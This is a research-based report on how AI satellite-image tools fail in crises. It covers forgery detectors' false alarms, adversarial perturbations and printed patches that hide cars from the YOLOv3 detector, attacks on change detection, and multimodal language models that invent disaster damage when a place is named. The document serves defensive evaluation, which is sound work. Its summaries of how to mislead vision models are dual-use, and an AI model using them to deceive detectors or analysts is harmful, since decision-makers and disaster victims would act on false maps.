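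The team that built GDD produced these results and wanted the benchmark to be hard. GDD also contains no radar images and no forgeries from a real crisis, so it cannot show how a detector would have handled the fakes that circulated in 2026. But the drop on unfamiliar images is so consistent across detector designs that an agency should expect a similar drop on its own images.

Detectors for ordinary pictures may have started to overcome this weakness. *Spherical Multi-Prototype Learning for Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection* (2026) reports that most existing detectors scored 46 to 75 percent on pictures that differed from the training images in content and processing. A new detector, trained on the output of a single generator, scored 95 to 98 percent. If that result carries over to satellite images, the Oak Ridge scores will soon be out of date. It is unclear whether it will, because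 genuine satellite images vary in ways that ordinary photographs do not.

### Why genuine images get flagged

The second and third Oak Ridge tests contain the same fakes, and AIDE caught 79 percent of them both times. Its overall accuracy fell from 89 to 81 percent because it wrongly labelled more genuine images as fake. It correctly identified 98 percent of the genuine images from familiar collections but only 82 percent of those from new ones.

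This happens because a detector learns what genuine images look like from its training examples. A new satellite may record different colours, finer detail or another pattern of noise, and the company that sells the images may sharpen or compress them differently. These differences can place a genuine image outside the range the detector has learned to accept. SimLBR's training deliberately draws a tight boundary around the genuine examples. Arndt and colleagues warn that this can be a problem in remote sensing, where genuine images differ so much between sensors and processing methods.

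Detectors can mistake genuine images for fakes even when they were trained on images from the same satellites. The most difficult of the three new collections, assembled for mapping buildings, came from the same four satellites as two of the training collections. AIDE still flagged 30 percent of its images as fake, compared with 14 percent and 10 percent for the other two new collections, and Co-Spy flagged 82 percent. The hardest images included cloudy scenes, low-contrast scenes, and landscapes with no buildings or trees. Yerzhanuly's convolutional network also sometimes mistook genuine desert images, cloudy ocean images and noisy tiles for fakes.

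A forgery detector is probably more likely than usual to reject a genuine image after a disaster, when people urgently need it. Agencies take images from whichever satellite passes first, including ones they rarely use, and the scene is often cloudy or smoky. A flooded plain may also be as featureless as a desert.

There is no simple fix yet. The Oak Ridge team tried a routine adjustment to the images from the most troublesome collection before running the detectors on them. It cut AIDE's false alarms from 100 to 81 and SimLBR's from 87 to 63, but raised DINOv3-sup's from 40 to 44. Starting from a vision model trained only on satellite images, which the team expected to help, gave worse results on the new genuine sources than starting from one trained on general web images. SimLBR recognised 45 percent of the genuine images when built on the satellite model and 79 percent when built on the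 web model.

### When most images are genuine

The benchmark scores come from test sets in which about half the images are fake. The share is almost certainly far smaller among the satellite images an agency or newsroom normally receives, although nobody has measured it. As with the damage maps earlier, when fakes are rarer, a larger share of flags will be false alarms, even if the detector's error rates stay the same.

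In the hardest test, AIDE correctly judged 82 percent of genuine images and 79 percent of fakes. If 10 in every 1,000 images were fake, it would flag about 8 of the fakes, but it would also wrongly flag about 178 of the 990 genuine images. About 4 percent of its 186 flags would be correct.

In general, if *p* is the share of images that are fake, *s* the share of fakes that the detector flags and *f* the share of genuine images that it flags, then

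share of flags that are right = *sp* / (*sp* + *f*(1 − *p*)).

The same detector gives very different results as *p* changes:

| Fakes among 1,000 images | Fakes flagged | Genuine images flagged | Share of flags that are right | Share of unflagged images that are fake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8 | 178 | 4% | 0.3% |
| 100 | 79 | 162 | 33% | 3% |
| 500 | 395 | 90 | 81% | 20% |

A much better detector helps but doesn't remove the problem. If it judged 97 percent of both fake and genuine images correctly, it would flag about 10 fakes and 30 genuine images in the first case, so three flags in four would be wrong. Training helped the intelligence analysts mainly with genuine pictures, which matters because most mistakes are false alarms when nearly every image is genuine.

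An agency that discarded every flagged image would lose 178 genuine ones along with 8 fakes. The same tool is useful for deciding which images to check first. A team that could not examine all 1,000 images closely could examine the 186 flagged ones and expect to find 8 of the 10 fakes. For each flagged image, the team could check who supplied it and look for another satellite's image of the same place. A model trained on similar forgeries to mark altered regions could show the team where to look.

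A flag is also stronger evidence when there is already reason to doubt the image. An anonymous picture that went viral an hour after an explosion is far more likely to be fake than a file straight from a satellite operator, so the last row of the table may fit it better. Detectors also do much better on images from generators they were trained on, as the first Oak Ridge test shows, so they are useful for finding fakes made with known tools.

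Even so, some decisions need more certainty than a detector can give. Kamali and colleagues recount that after a minor earthquake in England in December 2025, someone posted an AI-generated picture showing severe damage to Carlisle Bridge in Lancaster. Network Rail, which runs Britain's railway tracks, stopped trains until staff had inspected the bridge, and 32 services ran late. If its managers had thought the picture equally likely to be real or fake, and a detector like AIDE had flagged it as fake, there would still have been almost a one in five chance that the bridge was badly damaged, so they would have had to send inspectors anyway.

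Correctly identifying an image as genuine also doesn't show that its caption is true. A perfect detector would have passed the genuine "before" picture in the Bahrain case, and it would also pass old images of another flood or war.

Any detector's test scores will also go out of date. Zhao told SpaceNews that generators keep overtaking detection methods, and that those based on visual flaws or statistical traces will probably become less reliable as synthetic images improve. The new results on ordinary pictures suggest that detection can catch up again, at least for a while. An agency that uses a detector therefore has to keep testing it on fakes from new generators. It also has to test it on genuine images from the satellites it relies on, including cloudy ones, because those will produce most of its false alarms.

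## How easily are object detectors misled, and can they be hardened?

An image that passes a forgery detector can still mislead models that look for aircraft, vehicles or damaged buildings. Someone may have turned it into an adversarial example or changed the scene in front of the camera.

Czaja, Fendley and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples in Remote Sensing*, gave what they believed was the first demonstration of adversarial examples on satellite images. They tested a scene classifier with full knowledge of how it worked. They took 66 places with at least eight images each, all of which the classifier had labelled correctly, and digitally altered part of each image to push the classifier towards a label of their choice, such as "hospital" or "crop field". Depending on the set-up, the classifier gave the chosen label for 12 to 53 percent of the images and any wrong label for 38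 to 67 percent.

The team had picked easy conditions, with little cloud, a high sun and a satellite close to overhead, but the effect was still fragile. One alteration made the classifier label a helipad as an office building, but it failed on a similar-looking image of the same helipad. Vegetation, light and weather change between satellite passes, so an alteration on the ground that misleads a model on one pass may well fail on the next.

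Later studies found the weakness in many other neural networks, according to the review by Xu and colleagues. In *A Comprehensive Study on the Robustness of Image Classification and Object Detection*, Mei, Lian and colleagues (2023) ran the same full-knowledge tests on widely used scene classifiers and object detectors. Full-knowledge tests show the worst case, and under the strongest alteration even the best scene classifier got fewer than one image in 2,000 right.

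The results for object detectors were more varied. YOLOv5, a popular detector, ranked first on unaltered aerial images and in simulated fog, rain and snow. A different detector ranked first against each of four kinds of adversarial alteration, and YOLOv5 fell out of the top five against two of them. So an agency can't tell from a detector's performance in bad weather how well it would resist an adversary, and a detector that resists one alteration well may do badly against another.

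Models that answer questions about images can also be misled. In *GeoThreat*, Fu, Bai and colleagues (2026) steered both general and remote-sensing models towards false descriptions without access to the models' internals.

### Does the effect survive outdoors?

Most of these tests assume that an attacker can alter the image file on its way from the satellite to the model. Without that access, an attacker would have to change the scene itself. Mei and colleagues explain that the faint alterations used in digital tests are useless for this because a camera does not pick them up. A visible pattern computed to mislead a particular model, usually called an adversarial patch, can work outdoors. People can see the pattern but still recognise the object.

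In *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector* (2021), Du, Chen and colleagues tested whether printed patterns could hide real cars in Australia from an object detector. They trained the detector, YOLOv3, on overhead images of cars, then computed patterns to hide cars from it. They filmed three cars with and without the patterns, from a balcony about 40 metres up and from a drone at 60 metres, collecting more than 7,000 video frames.

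The detector gives each possible car a confidence score between 0 and 1, and the user decides how high the score must be to count as a detection. In the team's published examples, cars that scored above 0.9 without a pattern scored about 0.3 to 0.4 with one. With a cut-off of 0.5, which the team used when preparing its data, the detector would miss these cars.

On average, the patterns lowered the score to between 20 and 75 percent of its normal value, depending on the conditions. With the same general type of pattern, a white car standing in the sun kept 29 percent of its score in the side street but 75 percent in the car park. If its normal score were 0.9, it would score about 0.26 in the street, where the detector would miss it, and about 0.67 in the car park, where the detector would still find it. The two places differed in height, camera and surroundings, and the team had computed a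 separate pattern for each, so the test can't show which of these differences mattered.

It is also unclear how much of the outdoor effect came from the patterns' design. In Du and colleagues' computer tests, designed patterns cut the detector's confidence by 60 to 88 percent, and random ones cut it by 22 to 51 percent. They used only designed patterns outdoors, so some of the lost confidence there may have occurred simply because the cars looked odd.

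Woo and Lee (2026), in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, also tested patches against YOLOv3, at Incheon National University in South Korea. In computer tests, the most effective type of pattern cut the detector's confidence by 86 percent, and the main alternative cut it by 73 percent. Outdoors, in a side street, the first type cut confidence by only 25 to 57 percent, and the alternative cut it by 66 to 80 percent. Computer tests are therefore a poor guide to which patterns would be dangerous in practice, and developers who tune a defence against the pattern that does best on the computer may be preparing for the wrong threat.

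Woo and Lee describe outdoor trials in their text, but they credit the results in their outdoor table to Du and colleagues, and the scores and frame counts are the same as in the Australian study, so their paper does not add a second field test. Only the computer results are new. The outdoor evidence in both papers comes from the same three cars, and Woo and Lee caution that one detector and a few vehicles and places are not enough to generalise from.

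### How far is a car park from a satellite?

Both studies assume that the adversary knows everything about the detector. This could be realistic for an organisation that runs a public model unchanged, one of the examples Du and colleagues give, but for other organisations it is a worst case. An adversary who had to guess which model was in use would need patterns made against one detector to work on another. The earlier work that Du's team reviews suggests that this transfer is patchy. Patterns often did little against a detector of another design, and those made against YOLOv2 worked poorly even on its successor, YOLOv3.

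YOLOv3 dates from 2018. Woo and Lee chose it partly because its scores are easy to interpret, which is a sensible reason in a laboratory, but organisations can use newer detectors. These two studies don't show whether a newer detector would do better or worse.

The most obvious difference is height. Imaging satellites fly several hundred kilometres up, roughly ten thousand times higher than the drone over the car park. Their optics are far more powerful, though, so it is better to compare how much ground each pixel covers. The sharpest commercial satellites record about 30 centimetres per pixel, which makes a typical car some 15 pixels long. Much of the detail in a printed pattern would disappear at that scale, and haze would blur it further. Czaja's team found that alterations were less likely to succeed when they filled fewer pixels. In *EVD4UAV* (2024), a benchmark of drone images taken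 at different altitudes, alterations that covered few pixels were also less effective from higher up, and against one detector the effect dropped sharply at 90 metres.

Distance gives less protection to larger objects such as ships and aircraft. It also gives little protection when the images come from drones, which armies and disaster teams both fly at heights much closer to those in the Australian test. The results apply most directly to drone images. They have little relevance to flood maps made from Sentinel-1 data, because both studies used ordinary colour photographs rather than radar, and a car would be too small to make out in a 20-metre cell.

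DARPA, the US military's advanced research agency, has reached a similar view of the wider field. It says that researchers usually test such attacks under "relatively pristine control" compared with a battlefield, that nobody has demonstrated them in operational settings, and that the risks to deployed AI systems "remain largely unknown". DARPA was describing public evidence and wants to fund more research, but it would have had good reason to cite a confirmed battlefield case if it could have done so openly.

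### Tyres on bombers

The best-known battlefield example used car tyres rather than a computed pattern. In August 2023 a satellite photographed a Russian Tu-95 bomber at Engels-2 Air Base with tyres laid across its wings and body. Ukrainian drones had attacked the base repeatedly. Some observers thought the tyres were physical protection. The military news site The War Zone argued that they were more likely meant to confuse missiles that find a target by comparing their camera image with a stored picture.

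A year later, at an event in Washington, Schuyler Moore, the chief technology officer of US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, called tyres a "classic unclassified example". She said many computer-vision models have difficulty recognising a plane from above if someone puts tyres on its wings (transcript, CSIS, *AI and Advanced Technologies in the Fight*, 2024).

The War Zone's *Russia Covering Aircraft With Tires Is About Confusing Image-Matching Missile Seekers* (2024) took this as confirmation of its theory, but the transcript supports a narrower claim. In that remark Moore named neither Russia nor a base, and she did not say why anybody had laid the tyres. She also gave no figures for how many models failed or how badly. The War Zone's theory concerns missiles that use infrared cameras, while Moore was talking about models that search overhead pictures.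 Her remark is good evidence that US officials had seen ordinary clutter disrupt an object detector, but weak evidence about Russian intentions.

Journalists identified the types of bomber from commercial satellite images despite the tyres, which they could also see. An analyst who looked at the image would have corrected the model's mistake, but an officer who received only a count of aircraft would not have known about it.

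Moore's main concern was how slowly models catch up. If an organisation updates its model only twice a year, an enemy who starts covering equipment in a new way has months before the model can recognise it, and can change the covering again the day after the update. Gregory Allen, who chaired the CSIS event, cited a colleague's view that models in Ukraine need to change every week because Russian tactics do. At the time of the event, Central Command was about to test one answer in an exercise called Desert Sentry, in which five groups of users would get models from five companies and try to adapt them without help from the companies' engineers. Moore presented this as a hypothesis that might be wrong.

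Russia has also painted the outlines of aircraft on the ground at Engels-2. If this worked, it would cause the opposite error, and a model would report a bomber where there was only paint. Decoys may be getting less effective as models improve. In August 2024, General David Allvin, then the US Air Force's chief of staff, said that an inflatable F-35 would no longer persuade anyone and that crude decoys would waste money because advanced algorithms would discount them immediately. He was arguing for better American decoys, and he gave no test results either.

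Camouflage remains a problem for automatic systems. Ihor Matviyuk, who directs a Ukrainian company that makes partly autonomous drones, told Air Force Times in 2026 that automatic targeting works well on uncamouflaged targets but captures less than half of the targets at the front, because they are camouflaged. He gave no count of targets, but he had little commercial reason to understate what such systems can do.

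### Failure without an adversary

Object detectors also fail when nobody is trying to mislead them. Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* reports on a test that Major General Daniel Simpson, then a senior US Air Force intelligence official, described in December 2021. The Air Force first gave an experimental target-recognition model data from a sensor that viewed a single surface-to-surface missile at an angle, then switched to a sensor that looked for several missiles from almost directly above. On the new data the model was right about 25 percent of the time, but its confidence was 90 percent.

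Simpson blamed the training data: "it was confidently wrong. And that's not the algorithm's fault." The change in viewing angle would seem trivial to a person, who can recognise a missile from the side or from above. But a model trained only on images of missiles taken at a slant has no reliable basis for recognising one from overhead. Armies often have plenty of images from one viewpoint and very few from others, because they can't photograph a rival's missiles at will.

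Simpson didn't say how many images were in the test or how the Air Force measured confidence, and the 25 percent figure was approximate. The model was also experimental and is now several years old. But the gap between its confidence and its accuracy is so large that the exact figure hardly matters. If the model had identified 1,000 objects as missiles in the second set of data, a commander who trusted its confidence would have expected about 900 to be real, but only about 250 would have been.

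Maven, a system the US military uses, had similar trouble. According to Pentagon data that Bloomberg published in 2024, it correctly identified objects about 60 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent for human analysts. In bad weather or poor visibility, its accuracy fell below 30 percent. Air Force Times repeated these figures in 2026, but they are at least two years old and are weak evidence of what current models can do. They are more useful for showing how much weather can affect accuracy.

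Woo and Lee ran computer tests of both weather and deliberate interference on the same detector, so the two effects can be compared. They measured accuracy by mean average precision, a standard score that rises as a detector finds more of the objects and raises fewer false alarms. A perfect score is 100 percent.

| What the detector was given | Accuracy score | Points lost |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered images | 56% | – |
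| Simulated weather, no pattern | 34% | 22 |
| Random patterns, no weather | 20–40% | 17–36 |
| Designed patterns, no weather | 4–11% | 45–52 |

Simulated weather alone did slightly less than half as much damage as patterns the researchers had computed, with full knowledge of the detector, to defeat it. Two of the three types of random pattern did more damage than the weather, and the third did somewhat less. In normal operations, bad weather is common and computed patterns are, as far as anyone knows, very rare, so ordinary unfamiliar conditions probably cause far more of a detector's errors than adversaries do.

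Disasters tend to create these conditions for both object detectors and forgery detectors. A high confidence score then offers little reassurance, because it comes from the same limited training. An agency would learn more by labelling a few hundred recent images by hand and checking how often the model was right when it reported 90 percent confidence.

### Training on altered images

The most common way to harden a model is adversarial training, in which developers create altered images during training and give them to the model with the correct labels, so that it gradually learns to ignore the alterations. Xu and colleagues report that this greatly increased the resistance of scene classifiers for satellite images. But the first experiments tested the hardened models against only one simple, early method of altering images, which is the easiest kind of test to pass. It is unclear whether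 the models would have withstood a method they had not been trained to resist.

According to Xu's team, adversarial training significantly reduces a model's accuracy on ordinary images. It also requires many labelled images, which are scarce in remote sensing, so some researchers have tried adding unlabelled images to the training.

Whether the trade is worth making depends on how often a model meets altered images. Suppose hardening lowers accuracy on ordinary images by *c* percentage points and raises it on altered images by *g* points, and that a share *p* of all images are altered. The model then makes fewer mistakes overall only if

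*p* > *c* / (*c* + *g*).

If hardening lowers accuracy by 5 percentage points on ordinary images and raises it by 50 on altered ones, more than 9 percent of images would have to be altered for hardening to reduce total errors. If one image in 1,000 were altered, the hardened model would make nearly 5 more mistakes per 100 images than the original. These numbers are only illustrative, but most plausible values would give a similar result. A flood-mapping service that takes its data straight from the satellite operator would probably be worse off with the hardened model.

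This calculation weights every error equally, but an adversary would pick the errors that do the most harm. An army searching for a particular missile launcher might accept a few more mistakes on ordinary images. An aid agency mapping hundreds of thousands of buildings in a day has much less reason to, unless someone is likely to tamper with its images.

Results for object detectors are less encouraging. *ARMOR* (2026) tested several defences on detectors for aerial images, including against patterns designed to defeat the defence itself. The researchers also tried adversarial training by continuing to train an existing detector. They found this highly unstable, with bad results in every setting, and left it out of their main comparison. They were promoting their own new training method, so they had a reason to be hard on the alternatives. They also had little training data, and adversarial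 training might do better with more.

The other defended detectors in that comparison scored above 0.90 for both confidence and accuracy on unaltered images, so an ordinary test would not have raised concern. But patterns made against the original, undefended detector lowered their confidence almost as much as they had lowered the original's, which fell by 0.69 out of a possible 1. *ARMOR* concludes that these defences keep the weakness of the model they are built on. Many organisations start from a public detector and train it further on their own images, and this result suggests that an adversary might need to know only the public detector to mislead the retrained one.

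### Cleaning images first

Developers can also add a step that cleans or checks images, leaving the model itself unchanged. One approach passes every image through a second neural network that removes faint alterations, much as software removes noise from a photograph. Fu and colleagues mention newer versions that use diffusion models, the technology behind many image generators, to restore an altered image to roughly its original state. Another approach looks for a visible pattern meant to mislead the detector and erases it before the detector sees the image. A third only flags suspicious images. One such method in Xu's review uses the classifier's confidence scores to find them, based on the observation that altered images tended to end up in a few particular wrong categories.

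A cleaning step spares the agency from retraining its model, but in crisis work it could remove some of the real damage from an image along with any tampering. A network that restores images has learned what normal images look like, and a collapsed roof or a new crater is not normal. An agency would need to test the cleaning step on genuine disaster images before relying on it, and should keep the original file in any case. The alarm-only approach avoids this risk, but it has the same false-alarm problem as forgery detectors when nearly every image is genuine.

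Tests of cleaning methods can also mislead when they measure only how well a method locates the pattern. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (2025) compared many defences under the same conditions, mostly on digitally altered images. NAPGuard was best at locating the pattern, but NutNet protected the detector best, leaving adversaries with the lowest success rate. A defence can outline a pattern accurately and still leave the detector unable to recognise the object. The evaluation recommends measuring how accurately the detector finds the attacked object.

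Unlike that study, the *ARMOR* comparison was specific to overhead images. It included several methods that find and erase patterns, but they did not effectively protect the detectors against patterns that someone could physically produce. If both results hold more widely, an agency can learn little about how a method will perform on aerial images from its success on ordinary photographs.

Using several different detectors is a simpler measure. Two dissimilar detectors may disagree about an altered object that one alone would miss, because a different detector came first in each of Mei's adversarial tests and patterns that fool one design often work poorly against another. If the detectors disagreed, an analyst would at least know where to look. Woo and Lee suggest combining models in this way and checking whether an object flickers in and out of detection across successive video frames,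 but they tested neither idea. Combining detectors would not help if they were trained on the same narrow set of images, as in Simpson's example, because they would probably fail together.

### Public programmes

DARPA ran a programme called Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception (GARD) to develop more broadly effective defences. Its budget documents described existing defences as brittle because researchers had concentrated on one method of attack at a time and their testing had been weak. DARPA's *GARD* page adds that attacks had come to need less and less knowledge of the model while becoming more effective against countermeasures.

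The programme was due to end in the 2024 fiscal year, for which the Pentagon requested $10 million. DefenseScoop's *DARPA transitions new technology to shield military AI systems from trickery* (2024) reports that DARPA gave some of the tools to the Pentagon's central AI office and released others publicly, including some algorithms developed with researchers at Google. Matt Turek, a deputy director at DARPA, described the results as "state-of-the-art defenses" against both physical patterns and added noise. Even the best defences available in this field can still fail often, and Turek gave no figures for how much these ones helped, how much they reduced ordinary accuracy or how well they handled unfamiliar attacks.

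The public tools may have been GARD's most useful result, because anyone who buys a model can use shared tests to check a seller's claims. It is harder to say whether the military's own models became safer. Nathaniel Bastian, who manages DARPA's next programme in this area, Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER), told DARPA that there is no well-developed way to check AI systems already on the battlefield for such weaknesses.

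SABER therefore concentrates on testing, and aims to build a team that attacks the military's own AI systems under realistic conditions, as security specialists already do with computer networks. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (February 2026) reported that the defence company BAE Systems had won a $3.9 million contract for part of the work. Some of the team's findings will probably stay secret, since publishing the weaknesses would help an adversary.

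Civilian agencies have no obvious equivalent. In their survey of scene classification, Huang and Hu still describe reliable performance under adversarial conditions as "an open challenge", and they call for better tests designed around the characteristics of satellite images. Until those exist, an aid agency can at least ask a supplier how the model performs on images from a satellite it was not trained on, how it performs against alterations its developers did not prepare for, and how much any hardening has reduced its accuracy on unaltered images.

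## Can automated change detection be made to miss or invent changes?

An object detector processes one image, but people in a crisis often need to know what has changed, such as which houses a strike destroyed, whether a new launch site has appeared, or whether the vehicles at a base have left. In southern Lebanon, where many border areas remain hard to reach, displaced residents buy satellite images to find out whether their homes are still standing, and some buy images from several dates to follow the destruction. A single image can cost 200 to 500 dollars, according to Xinhua's *Satellite imagery offers an expensive window into war damage in S. Lebanon* (2026).

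The US National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA, 2025) announced a $24.4 million order for the satellite company BlackSky to detect aircraft, ships, ground equipment and railcars, and changes in them, at chosen sites. The order is part of a $500 million programme that buys finished products such as change detection instead of raw images, according to the trade publication ExecutiveGov. An analyst who receives only the finished product may never see the two images that were compared.

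Comparing two genuine images can still fail if they show different things. Arraf and Rizkallah (2026), in *Lebanese displaced by war turn to satellites to check their homes*, report a dispute over a convent in the Lebanese town of Yaroun. Residents say it was destroyed, and satellite images and video show the damage. Israel denies striking it and has cited a different building as proof.

Change detection software compares two images pixel by pixel, so they have to line up. *Exchange Is All You Need for Remote Sensing Change Detection* (2026) explains that a slight shift between them produces false changes along the edges of objects. Developers can train a model to cope with a constant shift. The method in that paper lost only 3 points out of 100 on one collection of images when the later image was shifted by 8 pixels. Emergencies are harder, because a new image may arrive without orientation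 coordinates, according to *Non-Registration Change Detection* (2025).

### A test of six models

In *On the Adversarial Robustness of Remote Sensing Semantic Change Detection*, published in August 2026, Yu, Xu and Ghamisi tested how badly tiny deliberate alterations to images can corrupt change detection. They used six models of three designs and four collections of paired images, two from cities, one from farmland and one from dry land. The models had to mark where the land cover had changed and name what it was before and after, such as bare ground that became a building. The researchers had full knowledge of each model and changed a pixel's brightness in each colour by at most 2 on a scale of 0 to 255, which a person would be very unlikely to notice.

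A model got credit for a change only if it both found the change and gave the right land cover. The six models' average scores ranged from 62 to 76 out of 100 on unaltered images and from 8 to 11 on altered images.

The models still found many of the places that had changed. Their score for location alone fell from 71–81 to 52–61, a loss of 23 to 32 percent. The loss was limited largely because the researchers had aimed at the names. When they aimed at location instead, the location score fell by 70 to 86 percent and the naming score by 73 to 89 percent. An agency therefore can't conclude that a map is sound just because its outlines match real changes.

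| What the researchers did to the images | Share of the naming score lost |
|---|---|
| Added random noise within the same limit to both | under 0.1% |
| Shifted both by up to one pixel | 1–3% |
| Altered both, using alterations made for a different model | 4% on average |
| Altered only the later image | 53–70% |
| Altered only the earlier image | 60–73% |
| Altered both | 85–90% |

Random noise had almost no effect on the models, even when it was as large as the changes computed to mislead them. This shows that the models were not simply oversensitive to small errors.

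When the researchers altered only the earlier image, the naming score for the later, untouched image still fell by 30 to 59 percent. The two images often have different histories. An agency may get today's image straight from the satellite operator and take the "before" image from a shared archive, where people have less reason to look at it closely. The agency therefore needs to know where both images came from.

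Alterations made for one model usually had little effect on another. The highest overall loss was 27 percent, between two models that share an encoder, the part that first turns pixels into features, and the loss in the opposite direction was 13 percent. On one of the city collections, the larger loss reached 53 percent. The generally weak transfer is reassuring for an agency with its own unusual model, but less so for one that builds on a popular public component. Yu, Xu and Ghamisi warn that weak transfer doesn't make a model secure, because they did not test stronger ways of attacking a model from outside.

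### Hidden, invented and mislabelled changes

The researchers separated three kinds of error, which have quite different consequences.

Altered images can make a model miss a real change. Depending on the model and the image collection, the alterations hid 2 to 44 percent of the changed area that the model had correctly found before. A relief planner would see a destroyed street as intact and might send nobody. A military analyst might miss a new launch site. Missed changes are probably the hardest error to catch, because people who use a change map tend to look where it shows a change.

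The models may also report changes that never happened. They did so on 4 to 67 percent of the unchanged area, although these figures include false alarms they would have raised without manipulation. Even at the lowest rate, if only 1 percent of the area had changed, about four-fifths of the area flagged as changed would be unchanged. A planner could send a rescue team to an undamaged district, and an analyst could report a military build-up that did not exist. But a false alarm at least gives someone a reason to check the images, and a quick look may be enough to dismiss it.

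Finally, the model may detect a real change but mislabel the land cover. On the city and farmland collections, at least 95 percent of the real changes that the models still found had the wrong label for the land cover before, after or both, compared with 70 to 91 percent on dryland images. These rates are high partly because the researchers had targeted the land-cover labels. The models also made some of these errors before the images were altered, and their labeling scores on unaltered city images were only 45 to 65.

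A model that confused "before" and "after" could label a demolished building as new. A planner would then leave the site off the damage list, and an analyst could mistake the clearing of a base for its expansion. Anyone who checked the site would find a real change, which might make them trust the label.

### How much the test shows

The four collections record ordinary changes in land cover, such as new buildings and cleared fields, so they don't show how a model trained to find missile damage would respond. The researchers worked digitally, with full knowledge of the models, and did not test any defences.

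The attacks were also designed to cause as many errors as possible, of any kind. An adversary would more likely want one particular error, such as hiding a single building, which the study did not test. A map that shows a quarter of the unchanged ground as changed would probably make an analyst suspicious, whereas one missing building would not. The scores therefore show how fragile the models are, but not how easily someone could deceive an agency unnoticed.

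Yu, Xu and Ghamisi report that a 2025 study by Hao, Dang and Li tested physical alterations against models that detect changes to buildings. Altering only the later image could make a model misjudge which buildings had changed. The field tests with cars showed that such effects can vary a great deal outdoors.

### Damage maps without an adversary

Damage maps can miss or invent damage even when nobody has altered the images. One cause is that a model judges a building partly by its neighbours. Damage usually comes in clusters, so a model can score well by looking at the surrounding buildings instead of the building itself. In *Neighbourhood shortcuts in building damage assessment from very-high-resolution satellite imagery*, Guo, Wan and colleagues (2026) tested nine damage models on a standard collection covering 19 disasters. All nine missed between a third and a half of the damaged buildings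 that stood among mostly intact ones.

The researchers then moved buildings into other scenes without altering them, to check whether the surroundings were responsible. They tested seven of the models and left out floods, because the damage scale defines flood damage by the water around a building. The models classified 73 to 87 percent of intact buildings as damaged when placed in a damaged neighbourhood, and recognised the damage in only 11 to 23 percent of damaged buildings placed among intact ones. The models also assigned damage to 56 to 89 percent of empty sites where the researchers had removed the building but kept its damaged surroundings.

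This weakness matters most in wars, because a missile can destroy one house and leave the rest of the street standing. The benchmark's overall scores obscure it because, excluding floods, only 10 percent of the damaged buildings in the benchmark have mostly intact surroundings, compared with 43 percent in the Turkish town of İslahiye after the 2023 earthquakes. The model with the best overall score ranked only fifth on buildings that differed from their neighbours.

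Guo and colleagues built a partial remedy that leaves the existing model unchanged and adds two small models, one of which is given almost nothing but the building. It cut by 40 to 69 percent the number of intact buildings wrongly labelled as damaged because of damage around them. It helped much less with real isolated damage. The nine models still missed 35 to 42 percent of the buildings with such damage, and some missed slightly more than before.

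Unfamiliar disasters are another cause of error. Cioppa, Blua and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging*, still describe performance on unseen events and regions as an open problem. Microsoft's AI for Good lab avoids part of this problem by training a small new model for every disaster on buildings that an analyst has just labelled. Robinson, Ortiz and colleagues (2026), in *HASTE*, explain that the "before" image in a real response may be years old or missing, so their platform can work from the "after" image alone. This also leaves one fewer image that someone could tamper with, but the model then has less evidence for telling new damage from old.

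An earlier version of the approach did fairly well after a 2023 tornado in Rolling Fork, Mississippi. Ground checks showed that 86 percent of the buildings it flagged were damaged, and that it found 80 percent of the damaged buildings. Such checks are rare. *Deploying Rapid Damage Assessments from sUAS Imagery for Disaster Response* (2025) reports only two known, formally documented uses of satellite damage models in real disasters, Rolling Fork and the 2023 earthquake in Turkey. Robinson and colleagues say their tools have supported more than thirty responses since 2023.

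### When the place name changes the answer

Some teams are developing disaster tools around multimodal language models, chatbots that can read images as well as text. In *Naming places makes AI models fabricate disaster damage*, Chen, Dai and colleagues (2026) tested 27 of these models on images from 43 disasters. They asked whether an image showed disaster-damaged buildings and varied only the sentence before the question, which named a place but never mentioned a disaster.

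| Place named in the request | Intact scenes reported as damaged | Damaged scenes reported as damaged |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.4% | 68.5% |
| The place shown, where a disaster had happened | 12.6% | 72.7% |
| A place without well-known disasters | 2.5% | 54.5% |

The disaster-linked name made the models more likely to report damage whether or not there was any, but no better at detecting it. Adding the date of the disaster raised false reports to 21.6 percent. In a simulated choice between an intact site and a damaged one, the models sent their only rescue team to the intact site 10.6 percentage points more often when it had the disaster-linked name than when it had the other name.

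Adding a "before" image tripled the effect of naming the place, even though the image showed that the buildings looked the same as before. For intact areas photographed after a disaster, naming the place raised false reports by 5.6 percentage points when the models saw one image and by 16.9 points when they saw the pair.

The models seem to be drawing on what they learned about past disasters. When the 14 models with downloadable weights did not recognise a recent disaster, naming its place and date did not raise false reports. In a real emergency, this would favour towns with a famous disaster in their past over towns that few people have written about. A wrong caption can also distort a reading. Naming the site of a different disaster raised false reports from 10.0 to 13.1 percent in the downloadable models, though not in the 13 available only through their companies' own services.

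Chen and colleagues used optical images and simulated decisions with no analyst involved, so they did not measure how often human reviewers would catch the bias. In the tests with both place and date, the cue raised false reports by 14.5 percentage points. Telling the models to rely only on the image cut this rise to 3.3 points, but also lowered their detection of real damage by 21.3 points. Giving them a separate damage detector's estimate cut the rise to 8.2 points, and giving them the true share of damaged buildings still left a rise of 6.6 points. An agency that uses a chatbot to summarise a damage map should therefore take the damage figures directly from the map.

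## What is known about falsified data from other sensors?

Crisis analysts combine satellite images with other measurements, such as the positions of ships and aircraft or the radiation level around a nuclear plant. These measurements arrive as numbers or as dots on a map, so a false one lacks the visual flaws that can expose a forged image, such as a copied smoke plume or a gibberish caption. A reader can catch it only by noticing that it conflicts with other information.

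### False positions in the air

Aircraft and ships calculate their position from weak radio signals sent by navigation satellites, such as those of the US Global Positioning System (GPS). Jamming drowns out these signals, and crews tend to notice quickly because their equipment loses its position. Spoofing sends counterfeit signals that make the equipment show a false position, sometimes without any warning in the cockpit.

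IATA (2026), the trade association of the world's airlines, reports that spoofing incidents in its database rose by 193 percent between 2023 and 2025, and jamming incidents by 67 percent. These figures count reports, so some of the rise could be due to more crews reporting.

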